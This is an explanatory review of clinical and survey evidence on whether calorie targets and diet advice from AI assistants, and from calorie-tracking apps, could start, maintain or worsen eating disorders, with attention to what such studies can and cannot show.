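# Diet Advice from AI Assistants and Eating Disorders: The Clinical Evidence on Harm

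## Eating disorders, diet advice and what counts as harm

Eating disorders are mental illnesses that disturb how a person eats and, usually, how they see their weight and shape. The best known are anorexia nervosa, bulimia nervosa and binge eating disorder. They tend to begin in the teens or early twenties and often last for years. Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any psychiatric illness.

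An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Many people now ask one for calorie targets, meal plans and weight-loss tips. Some of them are vulnerable users, meaning they have an eating disorder, have had one, or are at raised risk of one. Advice that helps most people lose a little weight might make a vulnerable user worse. Doctors use the term iatrogenic harm for damage done by advice or treatment meant to help, and the term can reasonably cover an assistant's advice. Almost nobody has measured that harm directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from related subjects, such as calorie-counting phone apps, supervised diets and chatbots built for patients, so any conclusion depends heavily on what counts as harm and which studies could detect it.

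### The main disorders

A person with anorexia nervosa has a significantly low body weight or has lost a clinically significant amount of weight. They intensely fear gaining weight and perceive their own body inaccurately. In *Eating disorders*, a chapter of NHS England's national mental health survey, Ridout, Young and colleagues take this description from the two standard diagnostic manuals. Most people with anorexia restrict what they eat, and some exercise to excess.

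Atypical anorexia involves the same restriction, marked weight loss and fear of gaining weight as anorexia nervosa, and differs only in that the person is not underweight, according to *The impact of weight and race on perceptions of anorexia nervosa*. Despite its name, *Weight Stigma in the Development, Maintenance, and Treatment of Eating Disorders* describes the atypical form as the more common of the two and about as severe. Patients whose accounts appear in *A Weight‐Inclusive Approach to Restrictive Eating Disorders* recalled health professionals who overlooked the illness and encouraged them to lose weight. An assistant could easily make the same mistake, because a user with atypical anorexia can state a height and weight that make a diet look sensible.

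People with bulimia nervosa binge repeatedly and then try to compensate, for example by vomiting, fasting or exercising excessively. Their weight usually stays in or near the normal range. People with binge eating disorder also binge, but don't regularly compensate. *Epidemiology of Binge Eating Disorder* (Keski-Rahkonen, 2021) gives the usual threshold as one binge a week for three months, with a sense of lost control and marked distress. Many people with the disorder have a high body weight, so they are likely to seek weight-loss advice.

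Disordered eating covers behaviours such as fasting, purging and binge eating, whether or not the person meets the criteria for an eating disorder. Far more people show some of these behaviours than have a disorder.

Estimates of how common eating disorders are depend heavily on how cases are counted. A review in the medical journal JAMA, *Eating Disorders* (2025), estimates that 2% to 5% of people have one at some point in life. Ridout and colleagues estimate that 1.3% of adults in England, and 2.5% of those aged 16 to 24, have one in a single year. Their study's strength is that clinically trained interviewers made the assessments, but the national figure rests on only 26 people with a disorder. It is also probably too low, because it leaves out 13 more people whom the interviewers identified as having a disorder but the survey's short screening questionnaire had missed. Van Eeden, van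 Hoeken and Hoek (2021) explain in *Incidence, prevalence and mortality of anorexia nervosa and bulimia nervosa* that counts from health services miss people because denial, stigma and shame keep many from seeking help.

There is less disagreement about the age at which eating disorders begin. Solmi, Radua and colleagues (2021) found in *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* that about half begin before 18 and about four-fifths before 25.

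The usual measure of mortality is the standardized mortality ratio, the number of deaths among patients divided by the number expected among people of the same age and sex in the general population. For anorexia, *A meta-analysis of mortality rates in eating disorders* (2025) reports a ratio of 5.21. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, objected that this analysis had counted some patients twice and mixed in a different measure of risk. Their stricter analysis found a ratio of 5.06, so the disagreement makes little difference to the estimate for anorexia. The JAMA review gives 5.1 deaths per 1,000 patients per year, or about one in 200. Suicide accounts for roughly a fifth of the deaths and heart problems for nearly as many. Most of these studies recruited from specialist clinics, which see the sickest people,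 so the ratio for everyone with anorexia is probably lower.

The figures for the other two disorders are less certain. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders* found no evidence of raised mortality among people with bulimia in English health records. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* (2026), which pooled 83 studies, found no significant excess mortality among people with binge eating disorder.

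| Disorder | Lifetime prevalence, from van Eeden and colleagues and Keski-Rahkonen | Age of onset (peak; median), from Solmi and colleagues | Mortality ratio, from *A meta-analysis of mortality rates in eating disorders* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anorexia nervosa | Up to 4% of females, 0.3% of males | 15.5; 17 | 5.21 |
| Bulimia nervosa | Up to 3% of females, over 1% of males | 15.5; 18 | 2.20 |
| Binge eating disorder | 0.6–1.8% of women, 0.3–0.7% of men | 19.5; 20 | 1.46 (three studies) |

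### Why someone might ask for help with a symptom

Unlike most people with an illness, people with anorexia often do not want to be rid of their symptoms, or want to be only some of the time. Clinicians call such symptoms egosyntonic, meaning that they fit the person's idea of who they are or ought to be. *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* gives the example of someone who values discipline and sees eating very little as a form of it, and losing weight as proof of it.

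*The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* describes interviews with 14 people who wanted to keep their anorexia, recruited through websites that promote it. They associated the illness with strength, achievement and control, but also described losing control as it took over. These participants were an extreme group. *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms* reports a survey of a broader group, people who had never had treatment. About a fifth of the responses gave attachment to the symptoms as a barrier to treatment, so it is common but not universal. One woman wrote, "Why seek treatment if it will make you fatter?"

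Some people who have lived with anorexia reject the concept. *'Terminal anorexia'*, written from experience, disputes that anyone can live harmoniously with so distressing an illness and describes a reality much more complicated than the word implies. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a person can hate the illness and still want to lose another kilogram. The pattern also extends beyond anorexia. *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* notes that some patients value binges, for instance as a release after long restriction.

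An ordinary-looking request to an assistant can be a symptom of an eating disorder. A user with anorexia may ask for a lower calorie target in the same words as anyone else, and an assistant that judges its answer by how well it serves the stated goal will then contribute to the illness. Some users give an explicit signal by saying that they have or had an eating disorder. Others give only an implicit one, such as guilt after a normal meal, and many presumably give neither.

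### Four kinds of harm

Diet advice could start an eating disorder in someone who did not have one. This is the harm that most people have in mind, and it is the hardest to study because new cases are rare. One of the highest rates that van Eeden and colleagues report is for Finnish female twins aged 10 to 20, who developed anorexia at a rate of 580 per 100,000 per year. A study of 1,000 such girls would find about six new cases in a year, on average. Even if diet advice doubled the risk, a study of that size could easily miss the increase. This is one reason researchers usually measure symptoms instead of diagnoses.

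Advice could also do harm more directly, by giving someone who already has an eating disorder a new target or rule that helps maintain it. Linardon (2026) warns in *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* that seemingly innocuous guidance about food or exercise can reinforce such a disorder. But eating disorders often persist anyway. Keski-Rahkonen cites average durations for binge eating disorder of 4 years in a Finnish study and nearly 16 in an American one, so showing this harm means showing that the illness lasted longer, or became more severe, than it would have without the advice.

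People who have recovered from an eating disorder can relapse. For example, someone who has been well for three years might ask for a plan to lose a few kilograms and fall back into old habits while following it. They may have no symptoms when they ask, so their history may be the only sign that they are vulnerable. An assistant learns of that history only if the user mentions it then or has mentioned it before.

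The last harm is delay, which can happen even when the diet advice is sound. A user who gets a confident, reasonable-sounding answer may put off seeing a clinician. Delay is already the norm. *The Unmet Treatment Need for Eating Disorders*, by Ali, Radunz and colleagues, reports that only a minority of people with eating disorders seek help from qualified professionals, and in the Finnish study about one in six people with binge eating disorder had received any treatment. But an assistant cannot delay treatment for someone who would never have received it, and it might bring treatment forward by suggesting it.

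### Three links in any claim of harm

Suppose a nineteen-year-old asks an assistant for a calorie target, follows it for two months and develops anorexia. Blaming the assistant requires three separate claims: that it gave the advice (the advice link), that she acted on it (the action link), and that acting on it left her worse off than she would have been otherwise (the outcome link).

The outcome link is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the assistant. She might have dropped the idea, got the same number from a calorie-tracking app, or found a forum that pushed her further. A bad outcome that follows advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice caused it.

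No common type of study covers all three links for the assistants that people actually use.

| Kind of study | Link it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers put test questions to an assistant and grade the answers | Advice | Whether real users ask such things, or do what the answer suggests |
| Reports and conversation logs from real use | Advice, sometimes action | What would have happened without the assistant |
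| Surveys and interviews with users of diet tools | Action, as users remember it | Whether users are right about what caused their symptoms |
| Studies that follow people over time | Outcome, in part | Whether people who were already getting worse chose to diet or track |
| Experiments that assign people at random to count calories or not | Outcome | Whether an assistant's advice acts like the assigned task, and whether ill people react like the volunteers |
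| Trials of purpose-built chatbots, designed to prevent or treat a particular health problem | All three, for that chatbot | Whether a general-purpose assistant has similar effects |

Studies without random assignment share a weakness that Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) describe for AI use in general in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. Distress can lead people to use AI, which can also deepen their distress. A survey that measures both at the same time cannot show which came first. Following people over time helps establish the order, but another factor, such as a growing fear of weight gain, may still cause both calorie tracking and later symptoms. Random assignment addresses this because chance alone then determines who counts calories.

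A trial could in principle randomise vulnerable people to get diet advice from an assistant or not, and measure their symptoms afterwards. But the more dangerous the advice looked beforehand, the less likely an ethics committee would be to approve the trial. Any estimate of harm therefore has to combine findings from different studies. If, hypothetically, an assistant gives risky advice in half of its conversations with vulnerable users, a third of those users follow it, and one in ten of those who follow it gets worse as a result, then harm occurs in about one conversation in 60. The rate of bad answers in a test would then greatly overstate the rate of harm, although one in 60 would still be a lot of people if millions were asking.

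### How studies measure symptoms and effects

Many of the studies measure the outcome with the Eating Disorder Examination Questionnaire, or EDE-Q, in which people report their own symptoms over the past 28 days. The common version has 28 questions. Six count episodes of particular behaviours, such as binges, and are not part of the score. The other 22 are each scored from 0 to 6. Some ask on how many days something happened, from none (0) to every day (6), and others ask how strongly the person felt something, from not at all (0) to markedly (6).

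These 22 questions form four subscales. One covers dietary restraint, which means trying to limit what one eats to control weight or shape, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The other three cover concern about eating, shape and weight. Each subscale score is the average of its question scores, and the global score is the average of the four subscale scores. The global score therefore also runs from 0 to 6, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

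A one-point change in the global score is substantial. On a question about days, one point is the step from "no days" to "1–5 days", for example, and a one-point change in the global score means an average shift of about that size across all four areas. Young women in the general population score about 1.5 on average and patients with eating disorders about 4, so one point is about two-fifths of the difference. A one-point change is not a diagnosis, however, and a low score is weak evidence about someone's history because it covers only 28 days.

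Three statistical terms recur in this literature:

- The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread; by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.
- An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, so that 1 means no difference; it is not the same as "times as likely", since rates of 20% and 10% give an odds ratio of 2.25.
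- A 95% confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well: for the English estimate of 2.5% among 16- to 24-year-olds, it runs from 0.8% to 7.4%.

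## Surveys and interviews with people who use calorie-tracking apps

Calorie-tracking apps, such as MyFitnessPal, total the calories a user logs and compare them with a daily target. Of the tools researchers have studied at length, these apps are the most similar to an AI assistant that gives calorie targets, because in both cases software supplies a number and the user tries to stay under it. But an app also keeps a running total and sends reminders, while an assistant does something similar only if the user keeps coming back to report meals.

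Most studies of these apps are cross-sectional surveys, which measure app use and symptoms at a single moment. For *Associations Between the Use of Fitness and Diet Tracking Technology*, Moody, Ross and colleagues (2025) searched 13 databases and found 27 studies with 10,584 participants. Seventeen of the studies were cross-sectional, and some covered fitness trackers such as Fitbit as well as calorie tracking. Eight cross-sectional studies measured disordered eating overall, and all but one, a study of student athletes, found more of it among users. Users also tended to report more dietary restraint and more excessive exercise, but the results for binge eating and purging conflicted.

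In experiments that told people to use a tracker, the difference in disordered eating mostly disappeared. The reviewers therefore say that tracking is associated with disordered eating, but don't conclude that it causes it. They also don't conclude that tracking is safe, because the experiments were mostly short and tended to exclude people at high risk.

The surveys are weak. Of the 21 observational studies that Moody and colleagues rated, only one justified its sample size and only 11 adjusted for any other difference between users and non-users. Most researchers wrote their own questions about app use, and the studies together used more than ten questionnaires to measure symptoms, so the reviewers could not pool the results into one estimate. The review also misdescribes an apparently stronger study, *Using apps to self monitor diet and physical activity*, as linking app use in adolescence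 to disordered eating years later. That study measured app use in early adulthood.

Two other reviews reach similar conclusions. *The link between the use of diet and fitness monitoring apps* (2024) covers 38 articles and draws no causal conclusion. *A systematic search and review focusing on the influence of health-tracking technologies* (Wallace, Koebbel and Heath, 2025) covers 15 studies of adults without a diagnosis and gives strong and weak studies equal weight. Seven of those 15 also appear in Moody and colleagues' review, so the agreement between these two reviews is weaker evidence than it would be if they had covered different studies.

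### The main surveys

The most quoted figure in this literature comes from *My Fitness Pal calorie tracker usage in the eating disorders* (Levinson, Fewell and Brosof, 2017), a survey of 105 patients with a diagnosed eating disorder, nearly all of them women. About 75% had used MyFitnessPal, and 73% of those users thought it had contributed to their disorder. *Engagement with MyFitnessPal in eating disorders*, by McCaig, Elliott and colleagues, gives the raw count as 57 of 78 users, or 54% of all the patients.

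Later papers often get this wrong. Moody and colleagues put the share of users at 83%, and Wallace and colleagues apply "almost three quarters" to all participants. The total also includes people who thought the app had only "somewhat" contributed. Moody and colleagues report that about 30% of users said it had contributed very much.

Linardon and Messer (2019), in *My fitness pal usage in men*, surveyed 122 men recruited mainly through fitness pages on social media. Just over half had used MyFitnessPal, and they scored much higher for eating disorder symptoms than the non-users (d = 0.91). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average user scored higher than about 82% of non-users. Nearly 40% of the users thought the app had contributed to disordered eating, though McCaig and colleagues put the figure at 47%.

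The largest of these surveys produced almost the same gap. Messer, McClure and colleagues (2021), in *Using an app to count calories*, questioned 1,357 adults, mostly women, and 71% of the sample had used a calorie-tracking app at some point. Users scored higher than people who had never used one (d = 0.94), and those who had used an app for longer scored slightly higher still (a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

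Both effects are large by the usual convention, but Moody and colleagues judge the differences across all the surveys to be mostly modest. In *Calorie counting and fitness tracking technology*, Simpson and Mazzeo (2017) surveyed 493 American students and found more dietary restraint in those who tracked calories, but tracking accounted for only about 3% of the variation. After they adjusted for gender and recent bingeing and purging, fitness tracking was still associated with eating disorder symptoms but calorie tracking was not, which fits poorly with the view that the calorie numbers themselves cause the harm.

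Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. The EDE-Q counts dietary restraint as a symptom, and a person who installs an app to lose weight is showing restraint by definition, whether or not they are ill. Linardon and Messer's gap was widest for dietary restraint (d = 1.06). In Messer and colleagues' survey, users and non-users binged about equally often (d = 0.04) and differed only a little in purging and similar behaviours (d = 0.26). But the overlap between dieting and symptoms can't explain the whole gap, because the men who used MyFitnessPal also reported more binges than the men who did not, and bingeing is not a form of dietary restraint.

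### Why people track

Users' reasons for tracking seem to matter at least as much as whether they track. Messer and colleagues compared people who used an app to control their weight or shape with people who used one for health. The weight-and-shape group had clearly worse symptoms (d = 0.74) and were more likely to blame the app for preoccupation with food, all-or-nothing thinking about food, anxiety and purging. Yet they also rated the app as more helpful.

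Plateau and colleagues' survey of 352 young British adults, as Moody and colleagues summarise it, had similar results with some exceptions. People who tracked their food for weight or shape worried more about their bodies and purged more than those who tracked it for fitness or wellbeing, but they did not show more dietary restraint. How often they tracked food made no difference to any of these. One small follow-up study also found that rising symptoms were associated with a weight-management motive but not with the type of app.

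In Plateau and colleagues' survey, 70% of people who tracked their food did so for reasons of weight or shape. This is the riskier motive, and anyone who asks an assistant for help losing weight has already revealed it. An assistant that treated this motive as a warning sign would therefore flag most of the people who ask. The motive may also be poor evidence of an app's effects, since people usually worry about their weight before they start using one.

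### What users describe

Interviews show in more detail how an app might make someone worse. For *Effects of diet and fitness apps on eating disorder behaviours*, Eikey (2021) recruited 24 women at an American university who had used such apps and identified themselves as having an eating disorder. Seven had a professional diagnosis, and most considered themselves recovered or in recovery. Eikey interviewed all 24, and the 17 current users also described their thoughts while using their app.

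Many of the women had become fixated on numbers. They knew the calorie content of everything they ate before logging it, stuck to foods whose numbers they knew and grew anxious when they stopped using the app. MyFitnessPal showed green while they had calories left, which felt like a reward, and red once they went over, which made them feel guilty and ashamed. Many described competing with themselves to eat less each day. Women using an app to support their recovery described the same problems.

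Several accounts describe users who treat the calorie target as a rule. Honary, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Healthy Eating and Fitness Mobile Apps*, ran workshops with eight young British women. One explained that a person who reaches the limit by mid-afternoon may feel unable to eat anything else that day. Another had kept to a low limit for seven months, and the app had never prompted her to reconsider it. People who are not ill do this too. Wallace and colleagues describe two interview studies in which ordinary adults followed the app's calorie limit without question, and only some noticed that it might not suit their needs.

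This is probably the finding that applies most directly to assistants. An app calculates a calorie limit from a few details the user types in, and an assistant often does the same. If the user has asked for something unsafe, getting a number back makes the request seem somewhat more legitimate. Honary and colleagues cite an analysis of one weight-loss app in which 1,261 of 18,601 female users, about 7%, had set a goal weight below the healthy range.

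Warnings did not work as intended. When a user closes the day's log, MyFitnessPal shows either a caution or a projection of future weight, and many of Eikey's participants found both motivating. The women in Honary and colleagues' workshops thought a projection could encourage people to eat even less. McCaig and colleagues read 1,695 comments about the app by 920 people on three eating disorder forums. Some called the app's safeguards judgemental or punitive, and many either found ways round them or moved to another app. A caution an assistant adds beneath a calorie target could fail in the same way. But none of these researchers compared different wordings or checked what users would have done without a warning, so a message that some people took as encouragement may still have stopped others from restricting.

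It is much less clear how common such experiences are. Honary and colleagues also surveyed 95 young people, two-thirds of them men, and report that 41 had some negative experience. The most common was obsessive counting or logging, which 15 mentioned. But the 41 include three people whose answers did not apply and four who considered their obsession helpful motivation, which leaves 34, or 36%. Honary and colleagues also asked directly whether an app had caused negative experiences, which encourages people to answer yes. Wallace and colleagues overstate this result when they attribute guilt, social isolation and a feeling of being controlled to almost half of the respondents. Only five fell into the category for guilt and food restriction, and another five mentioned their social lives.

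### What the surveys would show if tracking did nothing

Suppose tracking calories has no effect on anybody's eating, and 10% of a group of 1,000 adults are vulnerable. Vulnerable people worry more about their weight, so 60% of them track, compared with 20% of everyone else.

| | Track calories | Do not track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 180 | 720 | 900 |
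| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |
| Share who are vulnerable | 25% | 5.3% | 10% |

A researcher who surveyed these people would find vulnerability nearly five times as common among trackers, with an odds ratio of 6, even though the app had harmed no one. If vulnerable people average 4 on the EDE-Q and everyone else 1.5, roughly the averages for patients and for young women in general, trackers would also have higher symptom scores, averaging 2.1 compared with 1.6 for non-trackers.

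That half-point gap is smaller than the gaps in the big surveys. Eikey gives the standard deviation of EDE-Q scores among university women as 1.3 points, so the gap that Messer and colleagues found (d = 0.94) would be about 1.2 points. Selection as strong as in this example would therefore produce about two-fifths of that gap. The rest could come from stronger selection, from the overlap between dieting and the questionnaire, or from real harm. A survey taken at one moment can't show how much each contributes.

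Selection is probably strong. *Calorie tracking and energy balance* reports a survey of 5,902 followers of three fitness influencers. Among women who said they were eating less than they burned, the odds of tracking fully rather than not at all were nearly seven times those among women in balance. Men who were eating more than they burned also tracked more than men in balance, presumably to build muscle. The simplest explanation is that people take up tracking to pursue a goal they already have, but an app might also have pushed some of the women into eating less.

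The usual way to separate an app's effects from existing differences between users and non-users is to adjust for those differences. The studies that did so mostly adjusted for age, ethnicity, social class or body mass index, but people who match on all four can still differ in how much they worry about their weight. Linardon and Messer also adjusted for eating disorder behaviours and how much these impaired the men's lives, and app use still predicted higher scores. But they measured those behaviours at the same time as app use. If the app had caused some of the men's binges, adjusting for binges would hide part of the harm. And if the questions missed some of the men's worry about weight, the adjustment would not fully account for differences in worry between users and non-users.

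### How far users can judge the cause

Patients can describe what they were like before they installed the app, which a comparison of scores leaves out. Twenty of Eikey's 24 participants felt that their disorder had begun before they used one. Most of these women were therefore complaining that an app had made an existing illness worse or harder to recover from. Their accounts also suggest a plausible sequence in which going over the calorie limit causes shame, and the shame leads to stricter eating. Researchers could look for that sequence in day-by-day data.

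Patients' judgements about what caused their illness deserve less trust than their accounts of what happened. Asking a patient whether MyFitnessPal contributed to her illness suggests one possible cause and no others. Treatment may also have shaped her answer. A clinical psychologist told Honary and colleagues that clinicians actively discouraged patients from using these apps, and a patient who has heard this will probably look back on her own use differently. Counting calories in one's head is also common in eating disorders, so some of the 57 patients who blamed the app might have counted calories without it.

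In Levinson and colleagues' survey, patients who blamed the app more also had somewhat worse symptoms, though the correlation with dietary restraint was weak (0.25). The app may have done more harm to the patients who blamed it more, or sicker patients may be more likely to blame anything connected with food. All 57 patients already had an eating disorder, so the survey cannot show how often users develop one, or what share of MyFitnessPal's reported 180 million users the app harms.

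Users can also miss harm, or mistake it for help. In *Desire to Be Underweight*, Eikey, Reddy and colleagues (2017) examined forum posts by 13 users of a weight-loss app who had described its effect on their disordered eating. Eight wrote that it helped, four that it made things worse, and one that it did both. All seven who mentioned bingeing were among those who wrote that the app helped. But all 13 had set a goal weight in the underweight range. For some of them, fewer binges may have meant tighter restriction, which a clinician would be unlikely to consider an improvement.

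Still, some of the benefit may be real. National Elf Service's *MyFitnessPal*, a summary of McCaig and colleagues' study, notes that some forum members credited the app with preventing binges or purging, while others deleted it because it had led to a relapse. Clinicians also use food diaries in some treatments for eating disorders. A single rule about tracking for all vulnerable users would ignore either the people who find it helpful or those it harms.

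Interviewing people who did not choose to track avoids part of the selection problem. Wallace and colleagues describe a study in which Hahn and colleagues had 20 undergraduate women use MyFitnessPal for a month. Almost half afterwards reported guilt and worry, or more self-consciousness about their food, shape or weight. A randomised trial of the same app over the same period found no average effect on symptoms. Both results could be right, since a month of occasional guilt may be too little to change a symptom score. The women may also have had many of the same worries anyway and attributed them to the app because the interviewers were asking about it.

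## Studies that follow people over time

*Monitoring eating and activity*, a survey report by Plateau and colleagues, ended by calling for research that follows people over time, which can help show whether tracking or symptoms came first. One type is the cohort study, in which researchers observe a group for months or years without assigning anyone a task.

The ideal cohort study would record who tracks calories and later measure symptoms. Of the 27 studies that Moody and colleagues reviewed, only one small cohort study did this for tracking apps. The studies that followed teenage dieters are larger, but they measured dieting in general.

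### App use and later disordered eating

Project EAT (Eating and Activity over Time) is a long-running study of young people in Minnesota. One group joined at school in 2009–2010, at about 14, and answered a second survey in 2017–2018, at about 22. *Using apps to self-monitor diet and physical activity* covers 1,446 of them. Both women and men who used diet or fitness apps were more likely to report disordered behaviours, such as fasting or purging to control their weight or taking steroids to build muscle.

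The researchers asked about apps only in the second survey, but the link remained after they adjusted for fasting or purging at 14. Behaviour at that age therefore doesn't explain the link, but behaviour that began in the eight years between the surveys might. Someone who began purging at 18 and installed an app at 20 would look the same in the data as someone who installed the app first.

A follow-up in 2022 examined whether app use in 2018 was linked to later disordered weight-control behaviours. For *A mixed-methods longitudinal examination of weight-related self-monitoring*, Hahn, Bornstein and colleagues (2024) invited 691 of the participants, and 138 completed the survey. Just over half of these had used a diet or fitness app in 2018. The researchers counted how many of nine such behaviours each person reported in the past year and compared app users with everyone else, adjusting for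 the person's count in 2018, body mass index and background.

The table shows how many more behaviours the app users reported in 2022. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if app use had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| App use in 2018 | People | Extra behaviours in 2022 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| To manage weight | 41 | 0.89 | 0.012 |
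| To eat healthily | 42 | 0.67 | 0.052 |
| To be physically active | 55 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Any diet-focused app | 17 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Any activity-focused app | 40 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

An extra 0.89 behaviours is a large difference, since the whole sample averaged 1.3 behaviours in 2018 and 2.1 in 2022. But the researchers tested three motives and three categories of app against four outcomes, and this was the only significant result among the 24 tests. Chance alone would produce about one on average. None of the motives or app categories was significantly linked to the other three outcomes, which were binge eating, compulsive exercise and disordered muscle building. The finding about weight management is still somewhat credible because the researchers had predicted that motive would matter more than the type of app, and because earlier surveys pointed the same way. It still needs repeating in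 a larger group.

The result for app type is even weaker. Only 17 people used a diet-focused app, and the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from roughly half a behaviour fewer to 1.4 more. That range includes the 0.89 found for weight management, so the data don't rule out that app type matters.

The extra behaviours could also come from dieting itself, since many people in the comparison group presumably were not trying to manage their weight. To separate the effects of dieting and tracking, a study would need to compare dieters who track with dieters who don't. Hahn and colleagues go too far in saying their findings suggest that tracking "leads to" more disordered weight control.

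The study could also have missed harm. Participants reported in 2018 on apps they had used during the previous year, so adjusting for their symptoms in 2018 would hide any harm an app had already done. A better study would recruit people just before they first install an app.

Hahn and colleagues also interviewed 25 people who had tracked in the past year, chosen to range from no disordered eating behaviours to several. Some felt that tracking had come first and contributed to their disordered eating. For others the disordered eating came first, and the app either made it worse or made no difference. A few had never had disordered eating. One woman who judged herself for everything she ate used the app's daily total to reassure herself that she was not overeating. If the same app harms some users and reassures others, the average effect across all of them could be close to zero.

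The interviews and the survey gave different results on bingeing. Several interviewees said that low calorie limits left them very hungry, that going over the limit made them feel guilty, and that a binge followed. In the survey, people who had used an app to manage weight had slightly lower odds of binge eating four years later (odds ratio 0.82), but the confidence interval (0.29 to 2.27) includes a doubling of the odds. The survey's yes-or-no question about binges would also have missed any change in how often they happened.

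### Symptoms and later tracking

If people with eating disorders are more likely to take up tracking, at least part of the link in the surveys comes from selection. *Predictors of Food and Physical Activity Tracking Among Young Adults* (O'Loughlin, Marashi and colleagues, 2023) looked for this selection in a Canadian cohort originally formed to study nicotine dependence. The 676 participants answered questions about their health at about age 31 and reported at about 34 whether they had used an app to track food in the past year.

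Only 10 participants had a diagnosed eating disorder. Four of them later tracked food, compared with about 13% of those without a diagnosis (odds ratio 4.6). After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, the odds ratio fell to 3.3 (confidence interval 0.9 to 12.3) and was no longer significant. This is poor evidence that there is no link, because the best estimate is still more than a threefold increase in odds. The diagnosed group was too small for a reliable estimate. If three of the ten had tracked food instead of four, the unadjusted odds ratio would have been about 2.9.

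Eight of the ten people with a diagnosis tracked their activity, compared with just over a third of the others. This link remained after adjustment, with an odds ratio of 5.3, but the interval is extremely wide (1.1 to 25.9).

The results based on more people are clearer. About 20% of people trying to lose weight at age 31 tracked food at 34, compared with 8% of those who were not. People who felt more pressure to lose weight, more embarrassment about their bodies or a stronger urge to compensate after overeating were also more likely to track food later. O'Loughlin and colleagues tested 41 possible predictors, so a few of these links may be due to chance. But most fit the obvious explanation that people who worry about their weight are more likely to track what they eat.

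Even here the order is uncertain. The researchers didn't ask about tracking before age 34, so some participants may have been tracking for years. O'Loughlin and colleagues also point out that a health professional may have recommended tracking to someone with a diagnosis. The diagnosis would then lead to tracking for a reason that has little to do with the illness itself.

Project EAT gives mixed evidence on the same question. Boys who were dissatisfied with their bodies at about 14 had more than twice the odds of using a diet app eight years later, even after adjustment for body mass index. There was no such link among girls. Girls who used unhealthy methods of weight control had higher odds of using a diet app later, but this link was no longer significant after the same adjustment. In some groups, then, people who already have these concerns are more likely to start tracking, but eight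 years is a long gap, and a survey at 14 would miss worries that began at 19.

### Changes over weeks and within a day

Shorter studies can follow people from the day they start tracking. In *Mobile Food Tracking Apps*, Aslanova, Valieva and colleagues (2024) asked 26 Russian women aged 18 to 30 to log their food for a month in FatSecret, a calorie-tracking app. None had a diagnosed eating disorder or had tracked food in the previous six months. The researchers told them to keep their weight steady and held weekly group meetings about how they were feeling. The study had no control group.

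The women's dietary restraint hardly changed. They became less likely to eat in response to emotions or the sight of food, and their anxiety fell slightly over the whole study. According to the abstract, however, the risk of disordered eating had risen a month after tracking ended. That claim is based on a rise from 6.1 to 7.8 on a 78-point questionnaire where scores above 20 suggest a problem. The rise was not significant (p = 0.081), and neither was the overall comparison of the three time points (p = 0.144). Without a control group, even a significant rise could have come from something else in the women's lives.

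That average covers only the 24 women who finished. It leaves out two participants who quit after two weeks because they felt their wellbeing had got much worse. Leaving out the people who react worst makes tracking look safer than it is. These two were about 8% of the 26 participants, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. Among the women who finished, those who thought the app had harmed them more also had higher disordered eating scores, but this doesn't show which caused which.

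The study also provides limited evidence about dieting because participants were told to keep their weight steady. It tested food logging with most of the pressure to lose weight removed, while someone who asks an assistant for a calorie target usually wants to lose weight. The same caution applies to *Mobile weight self-monitoring adherence and eating behavior changes*, in which Savian Colvero de Oliveira, Nabwire and colleagues report finding no sign of increased eating disorder risk over 12 months of self-weighing within a structured programme.

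Berry and colleagues (2024) looked for much faster effects. As Moody and colleagues describe the study, 68 American undergraduate women used MyFitnessPal for eight weeks and answered repeated surveys, sometimes more than one on the same day. The study, like that of Aslanova and colleagues, had no control group, but the repeated surveys let the researchers compare each woman with herself. A woman's long-standing worries about her body can't explain why she shows more dietary restraint in the afternoon than she did that morning.

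Women who tracked more often over the eight weeks did not show more restraint on average. But when a woman reported more tracking in one survey, she reported more restraint in the next survey that day. The effect did not carry over to the following day.

Weight and shape concerns showed the opposite pattern. Women who tracked more often had more of these concerns on average, but tracking more at one point did not predict an increase in concerns at the next. This would be expected if worried women track more but tracking doesn't quickly make them more worried. Restraint, by contrast, seems to follow tracking within hours.

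The app may have that effect on restraint simply by working as intended. Someone who logs a large lunch sees how few calories remain and plans a smaller dinner. This may be harmless for a person without an eating disorder, but a few hours of extra restraint could matter for someone who already restricts severely, especially if it happens every day. The timing doesn't establish that logging caused the restraint, because a woman who decides at breakfast to eat less may both log more carefully and report more restraint later.

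Berry and colleagues found no sign that the link was stronger in women who began with more eating disorder symptoms, perfectionism or rumination about food. That is mildly reassuring, but the study had 68 participants, and detecting such a difference usually takes many more. The sample may also have included few women who were seriously ill.

### Dieting without supervision

People who get a calorie target from an AI assistant usually follow it without supervision. The most relevant cohort studies predate calorie-tracking apps and followed teenagers who dieted unsupervised.

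The best known of these studies is *Onset of adolescent eating disorders*, by Patton and colleagues (1999), which followed almost 2,000 Australian secondary school students for three years from the age of 14 or 15. Girls who dieted severely were 18 times as likely to develop an eating disorder as girls who did not diet, and girls who dieted moderately were five times as likely. The researchers counted partial syndromes, which meet some but not all of the criteria for a diagnosis, so their cases include milder illness than clinics usually see.

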